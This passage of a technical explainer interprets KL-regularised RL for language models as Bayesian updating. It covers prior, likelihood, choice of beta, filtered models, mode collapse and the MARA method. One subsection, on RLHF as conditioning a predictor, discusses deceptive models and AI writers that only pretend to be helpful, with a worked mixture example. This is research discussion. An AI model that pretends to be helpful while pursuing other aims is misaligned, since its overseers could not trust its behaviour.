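The policy must also give no probability to outputs that the reference model can't produce, since the penalty would otherwise be infinite. The posterior satisfies this condition automatically, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged however high the reward. Dymetman assumes that the reference model gives every finite string some probability, so the condition rules out no finite string in theory, but an output with a prior probability of $10^{-50}$ still needs a reward advantage of about $115\beta$ over an ordinary one to become equally likely.

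The identity holds for a fixed reward, reference model and $\beta$. If developers change any of these during training, the posterior changes too. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, adjusted $\beta$ in some runs to reach a chosen divergence, so the posterior for those runs kept changing until $\beta$ settled.

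## What serves as prior, likelihood and evidence

The optimal policy is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which has the form of a Bayesian posterior. For this to be more than an analogy, the prior $\pi_0$ has to express uncertainty about something, and the likelihood $e^{r/\beta}$ has to be the probability of some observation. How well the Bayesian interpretation fits depends mostly on where the reward comes from. It fits almost exactly when the reward is an automatic yes/no check, but only loosely when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences.

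### A prior over texts

In KL-regularised RL, the hypotheses are the texts themselves, just as the hypotheses about lost keys are the places they might be. Bayesian work on neural networks usually puts a prior on the weights instead, and treats the training data as evidence about them. KL-regularised RL has no distribution over weights and only searches for one good setting of them.

Suppose a reference model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. These probabilities are the prior. They describe how often the model writes each word, not how confident it is that the capital is Canberra. A model that had learned from well-informed people who like to joke could have the same probabilities. If "Canberra" earns a reward of 1, "Sydney" earns 0 and $\beta = 0.4$, the posterior probability of writing "Canberra" is about 95%. This increase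 doesn't show whether anything the network represents about Australia has changed.

What the prior describes also depends on the reference model. A model that has only been pretrained approximates how internet text continues. OpenAI's reference model for InstructGPT had already been fine-tuned on example answers, so the prior was closer to what the people who wrote those examples would say.

### The exponentiated reward as a likelihood

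The exponentiated reward can exceed 1, so to treat it as a probability we have to scale it by the constant $c$ from the coin example, which is the same as subtracting a constant from every reward. The coin example used the largest $c$ that works, but any smaller positive value would also work, so the reward doesn't determine the overall probability of the "optimal" event. For the three greetings, halving every likelihood would lower that probability from 0.29 to 0.15 and leave the posterior unchanged.

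In ordinary Bayesian statistics, $Z$ is the probability that a model assigned to the observed data, and statisticians compare two models by the ratio of their $Z$s. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* that when a constant can be added freely to each model's loss, this ratio can take any positive value while the posteriors stay the same. Comparing two reward models by their $Z$s is therefore meaningless unless something else fixes the constants. Comparing two reference models under the same reward and $\beta$ is safer, because the constant is the same in both $Z$s and cancels in the ratio.

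The word "evidence" is ambiguous too. Statisticians use it for both the observation and $Z$, and Korbak and colleagues also use it for $e^{r/\beta}$. It is probably clearest to treat the evidence as the event that the output counts as optimal. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood of that event and $Z$ is its total probability, both up to the same constant.

Even then, the developers in reward training only stipulate that the coin came up "optimal". Nobody observes that event, whereas the person looking for their keys did pat the coat.

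### Updating on a loss

Statisticians have a similar problem when they have no credible model of how their data arose but can say how bad a guess would be. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose updating anyway. For an unknown $\theta$, data $x$ and a loss $\ell(\theta, x)$, their posterior is

$$\pi(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\, e^{-w\,\ell(\theta, x)}$$

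For instance, the loss for learning about a median could be the distance $|\theta - x|$. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $w = 1$. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) calls the exponential factor the "loss likelihood". The language-model posterior has this form, with the output $y$ as $\theta$, the negative reward as the loss, and $1/\beta$ as the weight $w$.

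The framework also covers information that has no probability model. If an expert declares that $\theta$ is close to 0, Bissiri and colleagues suggest a loss such as $\theta^2$, without modelling how likely the expert was to say so. A reward resembles such a statement because it records which texts someone considers better, but not how that judgement came about.

They argue for the exponential form by requiring that updating on two pieces of information in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. They show that the penalty for leaving the prior must then be a KL divergence in the usual direction. In the example of the three greetings, we can split the reward into two equal halves, train on one half, and use the result as the reference model for the other. With the usual penalty, the exact optimum is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 whether we train on the full reward at once or on the two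 halves in turn. With the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, training on the full reward gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, but training on the halves in turn gives 0.27, 0.31 and 0.42.

McAlinn and Takanashi also arrive at the KL divergence, but from a different requirement. If a task consists of two unrelated parts whose losses add, and the default behaviour treats them independently, the best policy should do the same. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL guarantees this. They add that where a problem doesn't split into independent parts, the KL penalty is a modelling choice rather than a consequence of coherence. A reward for a whole essay rarely splits into a sum over its paragraphs, so this argument for the penalty is weaker for language models.

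Bissiri and colleagues regard the result as a valid update of beliefs, but McAlinn and Takanashi call it a "belief posterior" only when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Otherwise they call it a "decision posterior", a randomised rule for choosing actions, whose "prior" is just a default rule. Their test is whether $e^{-w\ell}$, summed over all possible data, gives the same total for every hypothesis.

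A binary optimality variable has a formal likelihood for any reward with an upper limit, because "not optimal" can take whatever probability "optimal" leaves over. Whether the event "optimal" means anything is still an open question. When it doesn't, it seems more honest to read the objective as a decision problem, in which the reference model is the default and the KL penalty discourages departures from it. This reading also explains why a spread-out policy needs the penalty to be the best one. For a decision-maker who only maximises average reward, randomising is optimal only among actions that tie for best. McAlinn and Takanashi point out that a preference for spreading probability more widely has to be nonlinear in the probabilities, and the KL term provides this nonlinearity.

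The Bayesian form doesn't determine the weight $w$ here. A likelihood has a fixed scale, so $w = 1$ needs no justification, but multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose $w$ without endorsing one. One is to make the expected loss under the prior equal to the expected value of $\log(\pi(\hat\theta)/\pi(\theta))$, where $\hat\theta$ is the most probable hypothesis. For the greetings this gives $w \approx 0.26$, or $\beta \approx 3.9$. For a model that says "yes" and "no" equally often it gives $w = 0$, which means no update, and Bissiri and colleagues advise against the method when the prior is flat. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* sets the scale by matching how posteriors behave with large amounts of data, but it is hard to see what that would mean for a single output with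 a single score.

Another of their suggestions applies better here. The weight $w$ determines how far the update shifts the odds between any two hypotheses, so specifying the desired shift for one pair fixes $w$.

### Pass or fail

With a yes/no checker, there is only one such shift to choose. Let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $\mu_0$ be the probability that an output of the reference model passes. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ multiplies the weight of every passing output by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the failing ones alone, so $Z = 1 - \mu_0 + \mu_0 e^{1/\beta}$. The pass rate of the posterior, $\mu$, is then

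$$\mu = \frac{\mu_0\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - \mu_0 + \mu_0\, e^{1/\beta}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{\mu_0}{1 - \mu_0}$$

Statisticians call the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds a Bayes factor, so $1/\beta$ is the log Bayes factor in favour of passing. At $\beta = 0.25$ a pass counts as evidence of strength $e^4 \approx 55$. Solving for $\beta$ gives the coefficient that produces a chosen pass rate:

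$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu} - \log \frac{\mu_0}{1 - \mu_0}}$$

| Pass rate of the reference model | $\beta$ for a 90% pass rate | Posterior pass rate at $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.15 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.455 | 98% |
| 90% | infinite (no update) | 99.8% |

Dymetman argues from these formulas that $\beta$ is a poor parameter to set directly. The same $\beta$ improves a weak reference model by a different amount than a strong one, so an experiment that holds it constant across models mixes up two effects. He suggests choosing $\mu$, estimating $\mu_0$ by running the checker on a batch of the reference model's outputs, and computing $\beta$ from the two. However, pass rates also differ between prompts. A $\beta$ of 0.25 would raise the pass rate from 50% to 98% on one question and from 0.1% to 5% on another, and no single $\beta$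 can bring both to 90%.

On the other hand, the required $1/\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of the difficulty. Once passes are rare, making them ten times rarer adds about 2.3 to it. Values of $1/\beta$ used in practice can be extreme by this measure. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a baseline for mathematics with a 0/1 reward and $\beta = 0.001$. Taken literally, these settings multiply the odds of a pass by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, which implies more confidence in a checker than anyone has. (Their code also rescales the reward, so the true exponent is somewhat different.)

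A checker of known reliability suggests a natural $\beta$. Suppose 99% of the reference model's outputs that pass are correct, as are 2% of those that fail. If we know only the checker's verdict on an output, conditioning on "this output is correct" weights a pass by 0.99 and a fail by 0.02. The Bayes factor is 49.5, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.26$. A perfect checker has an infinite Bayes factor, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$. But the measured error rates apply to the reference model's outputs, and training can find wrong answers that pass much more often than the reference model's wrong answers did.

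### The filtered model

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the posterior approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on passing:

$$\pi_{\text{filt}}(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/\mu_0 & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

The reason is that for every $\beta$ the posterior gives a passing output $\mu$ times its probability under the filtered model, and $\mu$ tends to 1 as $\beta$ tends to 0. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three pass, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. At $\beta = 0.5$ the posterior is fairly close, giving them about 0.18, 0.39 and 0.32 and leaving 0.06 on each failing output. At $\beta = 0.1$ each failing output has a probability of about 0.00002.

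The limit preserves the relative probabilities of passing outputs under the reference model. If an elegant proof was ten times rarer than a clumsy one and both pass, it stays ten times rarer, because the evidence supports both equally. Dymetman shows that the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence to the reference model of all distributions whose outputs always pass. That divergence is $-\log \mu_0$, which is 0.69 nats in his example and 6.9 nats for a question that the reference model gets right once in a thousand tries.

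How close the posterior comes to the filtered model depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filt}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$, is exactly $-\log \mu$ and shrinks to zero. Dymetman believes his proof of this convergence is new. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}})$, is infinite for every positive $\beta$, because the posterior gives failing outputs some probability and the filtered model gives them none. This is one reason the filtered model is hard to train towards.

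Developers can also define the target distribution with a filter instead of a reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never use a curse word but should otherwise behave as before. The target is then $\pi_0(y)\,b(y)/Z$, where $b$ is 0 for texts with a curse word and 1 for the rest. (Their printed definition swaps the two values, which would keep only the texts with curse words.) The Bayesian terms fit this case easily. The prior is the system's original distribution over replies, the evidence is that the reply contains no curse word, and $Z$ is the share of the original system's replies that contain none.

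### Rewards learned from preferences

A reward model's scores come from a probability model as well, so one might hope that they bring a natural scale with them. When labellers choose between two texts, the choice formula given earlier for four texts becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise contests:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(a) - r(b) = \log \frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)}$$

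A difference in reward is the log-odds of preference. If labellers prefer $a$ three times out of four, the difference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Setting $\beta = 1$ then gives a tidy rule:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times \frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)}$$

If the reference model writes $b$ twice as often as $a$, and labellers prefer $a$ by three to one, the trained model should write $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 3 to 2.

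This likelihood corresponds to an event. Suppose each output is compared with one fixed rival text that almost always wins. The chance that output $y$ beats it is then very nearly proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so conditioning the reference model on a win gives the posterior at $\beta = 1$. Requiring ten independent wins gives $\beta = 0.1$. In general, setting $\beta = 1/n$ counts the same evidence $n$ times. At $\beta = 0.1$, a three-to-one preference therefore shifts the odds by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

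But the result depends heavily on the choice of rival. Against a mediocre rival, a good text might win 90% of the time and an excellent one 99%. Conditioning on a win would then weight the excellent text only 1.1 times as heavily as the good one, whereas $e^r$ would weight it 11 times as heavily. Both weightings are reasonable readings of "people like this text", but they lead to quite different posteriors.

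A bigger difficulty is that log-odds of preference measure how consistently people choose one text over another, not how much better it is. If 99% of labellers prefer an answer because its formatting is slightly neater, the difference in reward is 4.6. If another answer corrects a subtle medical error that most labellers miss, and only 55% prefer it, the difference is 0.2. More careful labellers would raise the second number even though neither text had changed. At $\beta = 1$ the size of the update therefore depends partly on the labellers.

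Rewards often don't keep their original scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to a variance of 1, so their $\beta$ of 0.1 corresponds to 0.1 times whatever the standard deviation had been in log-odds. $\beta = 1$ has a definite meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, but the model provides no strong reason to use that value. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view currently offers limited guidance on choices such as hyperparameters, and $\beta$ is the obvious example.

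### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

By analogy with the filtered model, a pretrained model may still predict how text continues after RLHF, but under the added assumption that some condition holds. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that training turns the predictor into some sort of agent, possibly a deceptive one. They argue that if the hypothesis is false, every approach based on RLHF has a problem, because we would have no reason to expect that training won't produce deceptive models.

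The exact optimum of the penalised objective is the posterior, which is a reweighted version of the reference model's distribution. This gives this hypothesis some support, though less than it may appear to, because it doesn't show how a network produces that distribution internally. Each prompt also has its own posterior, so nothing directly constrains the model's behaviour on a prompt unlike any in training. The hypothesis is, in effect, that the network generalises as if it had learned one fact and applied it everywhere.

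Some rewards correspond to an obvious condition. If a model predicts what a camera will record and earns a reward whenever a cat is in the frame, the condition is that there is a cat. For a reward for helpful answers, the condition is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it could be that the writer is a very helpful AI, that the writer is an AI pretending to be helpful, or merely that the text is helpful. All three are consistent with a high reward.

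If we can describe the reference model as a mixture of kinds of writer, then by Bayes' rule the posterior probability of each kind is its prior probability times the average exponentiated reward of its texts, divided by $Z$. Suppose 2% of the prior belongs to helpful writers, 0.1% to writers who pretend to be helpful, and the rest to others. The helpful writers and the pretenders always pass the check, and the others pass 1% of the time. In the filtered model, the helpful writers have 65% of the probability and the pretenders 3%. The ratio between them is still 20 to 1, and in the exact posterior neither a smaller $\beta$ nor longer training on the same reward would change it. Only prompts on which the two kinds earn different rewards can do so. A real network needn't be such a mixture, and imperfect training could favour either kind.

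Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing rewards with a clearer interpretation. People could estimate the probability that an output has some property, and the reward would be the logarithm of that estimate. As in the earlier example of inoffensive texts, the posterior at $\beta = 1$ is then the reference model conditioned on the property, as people judge it. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, for example, the odds between two outputs can't change by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

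### When training also changes the prior

In all these cases the prior is a frozen model. Reasoning models allow a different arrangement, in which the evidence is a known correct answer and the prior itself is trainable. Tang and colleagues treat the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as an unobserved variable $c$. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $a^*$, the prior is $\pi_\theta(c \mid x)$ and the likelihood is $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$, the probability that the model gives the correct answer after that reasoning. Both are real probabilities, so this version has no arbitrary constant and no scale to choose. Training aims to raise the probability of the evidence:

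$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\right]$$

The JEPO algorithm maximises the right-hand side, an ELBO whose approximating distribution and prior are the same model. The KL term between them is therefore zero, and the objective does not include the initial model.

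Suppose the model has two lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.5, and they lead to the correct answer 90% and 30% of the time. The correct answer is the evidence, and its probability is 0.6. If the prior is fixed, the target is the posterior, which gives the two lines probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the prior can change, the optimum is to always use the better line, which raises the probability of the evidence to 0.9. Repeatedly computing the posterior and using it as the new prior approaches this optimum, with the probability of the better line going from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.9 and 0.96. After $n$ rounds the odds are $3^n$ to 1, the same as with a fixed prior and $\beta = 1/n$, because each round counts the same evidence again.

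Tang and colleagues also show how to restore a fixed prior. If the reasoning comes from the reference model, $c \sim \pi_0(c \mid x)$, and only the answer comes from the model being trained, the ELBO becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(c \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(c \mid x)\big)$$

This is the usual penalised objective with $\beta = 1$ and the log-likelihood of the correct answer as the reward, except that the reward changes as the model learns. The experiments used $\beta = 0.001$ instead and applied the penalty to the whole output, mainly to stop the format from collapsing and to limit drift from noisy updates. They also normalised the learning signal, so the runs optimise a reweighted bound.

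The bound can be loose. In the example with two lines of reasoning, it is −0.65, against a true log-probability of −0.51. Averaging the likelihoods of several sampled chains before taking the logarithm tightens the bound, to −0.58 with two samples. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Tang and colleagues found that the version with four samples did about as well on held-out questions as RL with an automatic checker, although its training used no checker. The method also works on data that no simple checker can score. On a collection of written proofs, it gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did.

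## How the strength of the penalty shapes the best distribution

As the penalty coefficient $\beta$ falls, the posterior moves away from the reference model and towards the outputs with the highest reward. For the three greetings, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, it changes as follows.

| $\beta$ | "Hello" | "Good day" | "Good evening" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the reference model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
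| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Even in the last row, every greeting has a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this in general and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, a common name for the loss of diversity. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because all but one or two of 10,000 greetings sampled at $\beta = 0.1$ would be "Good evening".

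### Without a penalty

At $\beta = 0$ only the average reward counts, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-rewarded outputs. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, which they argue is a separate problem from poor exploration and from a faulty reward. The best policy would still write only the top-scoring text even if training sampled evenly from all possible sequences, so that it missed no good ones, and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They argue that we would not want a language model that writes nothing else, even if that text really is the best one. They cite reports of less fluent and less varied text from models trained on reward alone, in tasks from translation to code generation.

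When outputs tie for the highest reward, the objective does not determine how often the model should produce each one. In a 2021 example from Khalifa and colleagues, a model earned a reward of 1 if its text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. A model could get a perfect score by writing all the varied texts that contain "Paris" in their original proportions. The trained model instead converged on a narrow set of texts that repeat "Paris" as often as possible, although repeating the word earned no extra reward.

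The repetition probably comes from the path that training takes. If each of 20 positions in a text has a 10% chance of being "Paris", the text earns the reward 88% of the time, and raising each chance to 20% increases this to 99%. So extra mentions help while the model is unreliable, and the reward gives no reason to remove them later. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in several other domains, where policies often settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions.

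Any positive $\beta$ would break the tie. At a tiny $\beta$, the posterior in the "Paris" example is almost the same as the filtered model, which has as much variety as the reference model's own texts about Paris.

### The log-ratio rule

To see how $\beta$ affects any two outputs $a$ and $b$, divide one posterior probability by the other. The normalising constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\pi_0(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

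Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

For any two responses, the posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Both terms are easy to compute for a real language model, even though the posterior probabilities are not.

As a function of $1/\beta$, the log-odds follow a straight line whose slope is the reward difference. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so two outputs can swap rank only once as the penalty weakens. If $b$ has the higher reward and $a$ the higher prior probability, they swap at

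$$\beta = \frac{r(b) - r(a)}{\log \pi_0(a) - \log \pi_0(b)}$$

As $\beta$ falls, "Good day" becomes more probable than "Hello" at $\beta = 1.44$, and "Good evening" becomes more probable than "Good day" at $\beta = 0.91$. Some outputs are never the most probable at any $\beta$. If the prior probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this would be true of "Good day", because "Good evening" would overtake it before it had caught up with "Hello".

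GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity after RL, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited compute would produce it. In one example, the reward function has two peaks. The lower peak has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the higher one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The rule predicts that the preferred peak changes at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$. When they optimised a small policy over 100 tokens, the preferred peak changed between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

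They describe $\beta$ as a knob for choosing between well-rewarded outputs that the reference model rarely writes and less rewarded ones that it writes often. The balance is very sensitive to $\beta$. In this example the higher peak is 0.8 times as likely as the lower one at $\beta = 0.15$, 1.8 times as likely at 0.10, and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. With more than two good outputs, usually no single $\beta$ makes them all equally likely, since each pair has its own value of $\beta$ at which the two are equally likely.

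### Small differences in reward

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities under the best distribution depends only on their reward difference and $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with a reward difference of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used. The higher-reward output is then $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely as the other.

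A reward difference of 0.1 is tiny for a reward model trained on human choices. On the original log-odds scale, it means that labellers prefer the higher-scoring text 52.5% of the time. A slightly different group of labellers could easily reverse that preference, and the posterior would then favour the other text by the same enormous factor.

Two long texts rarely have equal prior probabilities, though. If two solutions each have 1,000 tokens, and the tokens of one are on average 10.5% more likely under the reference model, that solution is about $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other before any reward training. This would cancel the effect of the reward difference. So a small $\beta$ doesn't always make the text with the higher reward more likely, and whether it does depends on how much the log-probabilities vary.

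### Equal rewards

Outputs with the same reward keep their prior probability ratio at every $\beta$, as they do in the filtered model. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this matters for verifiable rewards. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 15 times as likely under the posterior, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio. They point out that better exploration wouldn't change it either, because the exact optimum has the same imbalance.

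Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability. A posterior that inherits a 15 to 1 ratio fails this test, even though it is as balanced among correct answers as the reference model. In their preprint, they write that common settings tend to specify "unimodal" target distributions. In the abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), they write instead that the probability tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. With equal rewards, even this is true only if the reference model already favoured one region of correct answers.

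With a 0/1 reward, the exact posterior never makes a correct answer less likely. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, which is at least 1 because $Z$ can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time. In the filtered model these become 90% and 10%. The common method is still nine times as likely as the rare one, but ten samples now have a 65% chance of including the rare method, compared with 10% from the reference model.

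The same argument applies to pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The posterior's pass rate on each question is at least as high as the reference model's, so its pass@k is too. If training lowers a model's pass@k on some question, the model is not the posterior for that question, and the cause must lie in the training or in the limits of the network. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Dymetman, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in how a model approximates its target.

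### Other penalties

Adding a separate entropy bonus does change the ratio between equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the optimum when the objective has both a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ and an entropy bonus with weight $\eta$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta + \eta}\right)$$

The exponent on $\pi_0$ flattens the prior. When $\eta = \beta$, the exponent is one half, so a ratio of 15 to 1 between two correct answers becomes 3.9 to 1. But the entropy bonus flattens the whole prior, including the parts that make text coherent. A garbled sentence that was $e^{40}$ times less likely than a fluent one becomes only $e^{20}$ times less likely, and garbled sentences vastly outnumber fluent ones. The rewards are now divided by $\beta + \eta$, so the bonus makes the distribution much less sensitive to small reward differences only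 if $\eta$ is large.

Another idea is to reverse the direction of the penalty and maximise $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not, in general, minimise a forward KL to any fixed target. The usual "mass covering" intuition, that a model minimising a forward KL must give some probability to everything the target produces, therefore doesn't carry over to the penalised objective. The optimum derived earlier, $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, also preserves the prior ratio between equally rewarded outputs.

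The direction still makes a large difference when rewards are unequal. For two outputs with equal prior probabilities, a reward difference of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, this optimum gives the worse output a probability of about 0.5%, whereas the usual penalty gives it about $10^{-44}$. The worse output's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially in $1/\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the relative scales of rewards and prior probabilities. Li (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, instead treats the divergence itself as a powerful and neglected tool for keeping reasoning models diverse. For exact optima, both views hold, but in different cases. Changing the direction can't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward, but it can keep the probability of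 a slightly worse answer from becoming negligible.

### Changing the reward to equalise good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to alter the reward so that the optimum is diverse. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts from a threshold $\tau$ above which an output counts as good. Among the good outputs in a batch, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and replaces those above it with

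$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

A good output thus earns a bonus for being rare under the reference model. Substituting $\bar r$ into the posterior shows why the bonus has this form:

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}\, \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)} = \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The prior probability of $y$ cancels, so every good output gets the same weight as the anchor.

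Suppose a model writes a common correct answer with probability 0.15, a rare correct answer with probability 0.01, and wrong answers otherwise. With a 0/1 reward and $\beta = 0.25$, the usual posterior gives the two correct answers probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.06. MARA raises the reward of the rare answer from 1 to 1.68, which gives each correct answer a probability of about 0.48. At $\beta = 0.001$ the bonus would be only 0.003, because the posterior is then very sensitive to small differences in reward.

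In Bayesian terms, MARA replaces the prior over good outputs with a uniform one. This is sensible if there are only a few good outputs, but risky for long texts. If a checker reads only the final answer, a clear derivation and a string of random tokens both pass when they end with the right number, so MARA's exact target makes them equally likely. Nearly all the strings that pass are nonsense, so the target would put nearly all its probability on nonsense. Without a limit on length, the weights would add up to infinity and the target would not exist. In practice, a policy that starts out fluent rarely produces such strings, so training may never encounter them. MARA therefore needs either training that stops well short of its own optimum or a reward that also measures fluency.

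The preprint tests MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and state its choice in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-regularised RL runs that learned the task ended up giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and earned similar rewards.

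This is good evidence that MARA helps, but weaker evidence that the objective caused the collapse. Both answers earn the same reward, so the exact posterior has the same ratio of correctly formatted 1s to 2s as the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues report that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model favoured. The others must have settled on 2, which is not optimal for any positive $\beta$. Even the runs that settled on 1 probably gave it more probability than the posterior does, unless the reference model almost never wrote a correctly formatted 2.

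For the second task, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on conversations with users, using a reward model to score its answers. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard RL algorithms that score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. A different reward model then scored the trained models' answers to new creative prompts, with ten answers per prompt.

| Method | Training reward | Reward on new prompts | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
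|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward on new prompts and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. With the usual reverse penalty, MARA's advantage over RLOO is within the noise on both. With the forward penalty, the advantage is roughly two standard errors on each, but the derivation above doesn't apply to that version because it assumes the posterior of the reverse penalty. Neither version improved variety of meaning, which the preprint measures by comparing numerical representations of the answers.

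The last task was drug design, where a model writes molecules as strings and is limited to 10,000 reward evaluations. Methods were scored by the number of unique molecules they found with a reward above a threshold. On one reward function, MARA found 6,834 molecules at a threshold of 0.8, and REINVENT, an established baseline, found 6,569. At 0.85, MARA found 1,796 and REINVENT 1,614. On a stricter reward function, MARA found 5,635 to REINVENT's 5,433 at 0.8, and 1,235 to 1,098 at 0.85. These results use one setting of a parameter that controls the weight of the reward. The appendix adds two more settings, and MARA found more molecules in nine of the twelve comparisons. REINVENT found more in the other three, all at the middle setting, and one of these was the highest count at any setting for the stricter reward at 0.85. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

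The project page for the conference paper *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) says that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, exactly as the theory predicts. The preprint's results support this clearly for the task of choosing between 1 and 2, but only modestly for the other two tasks.

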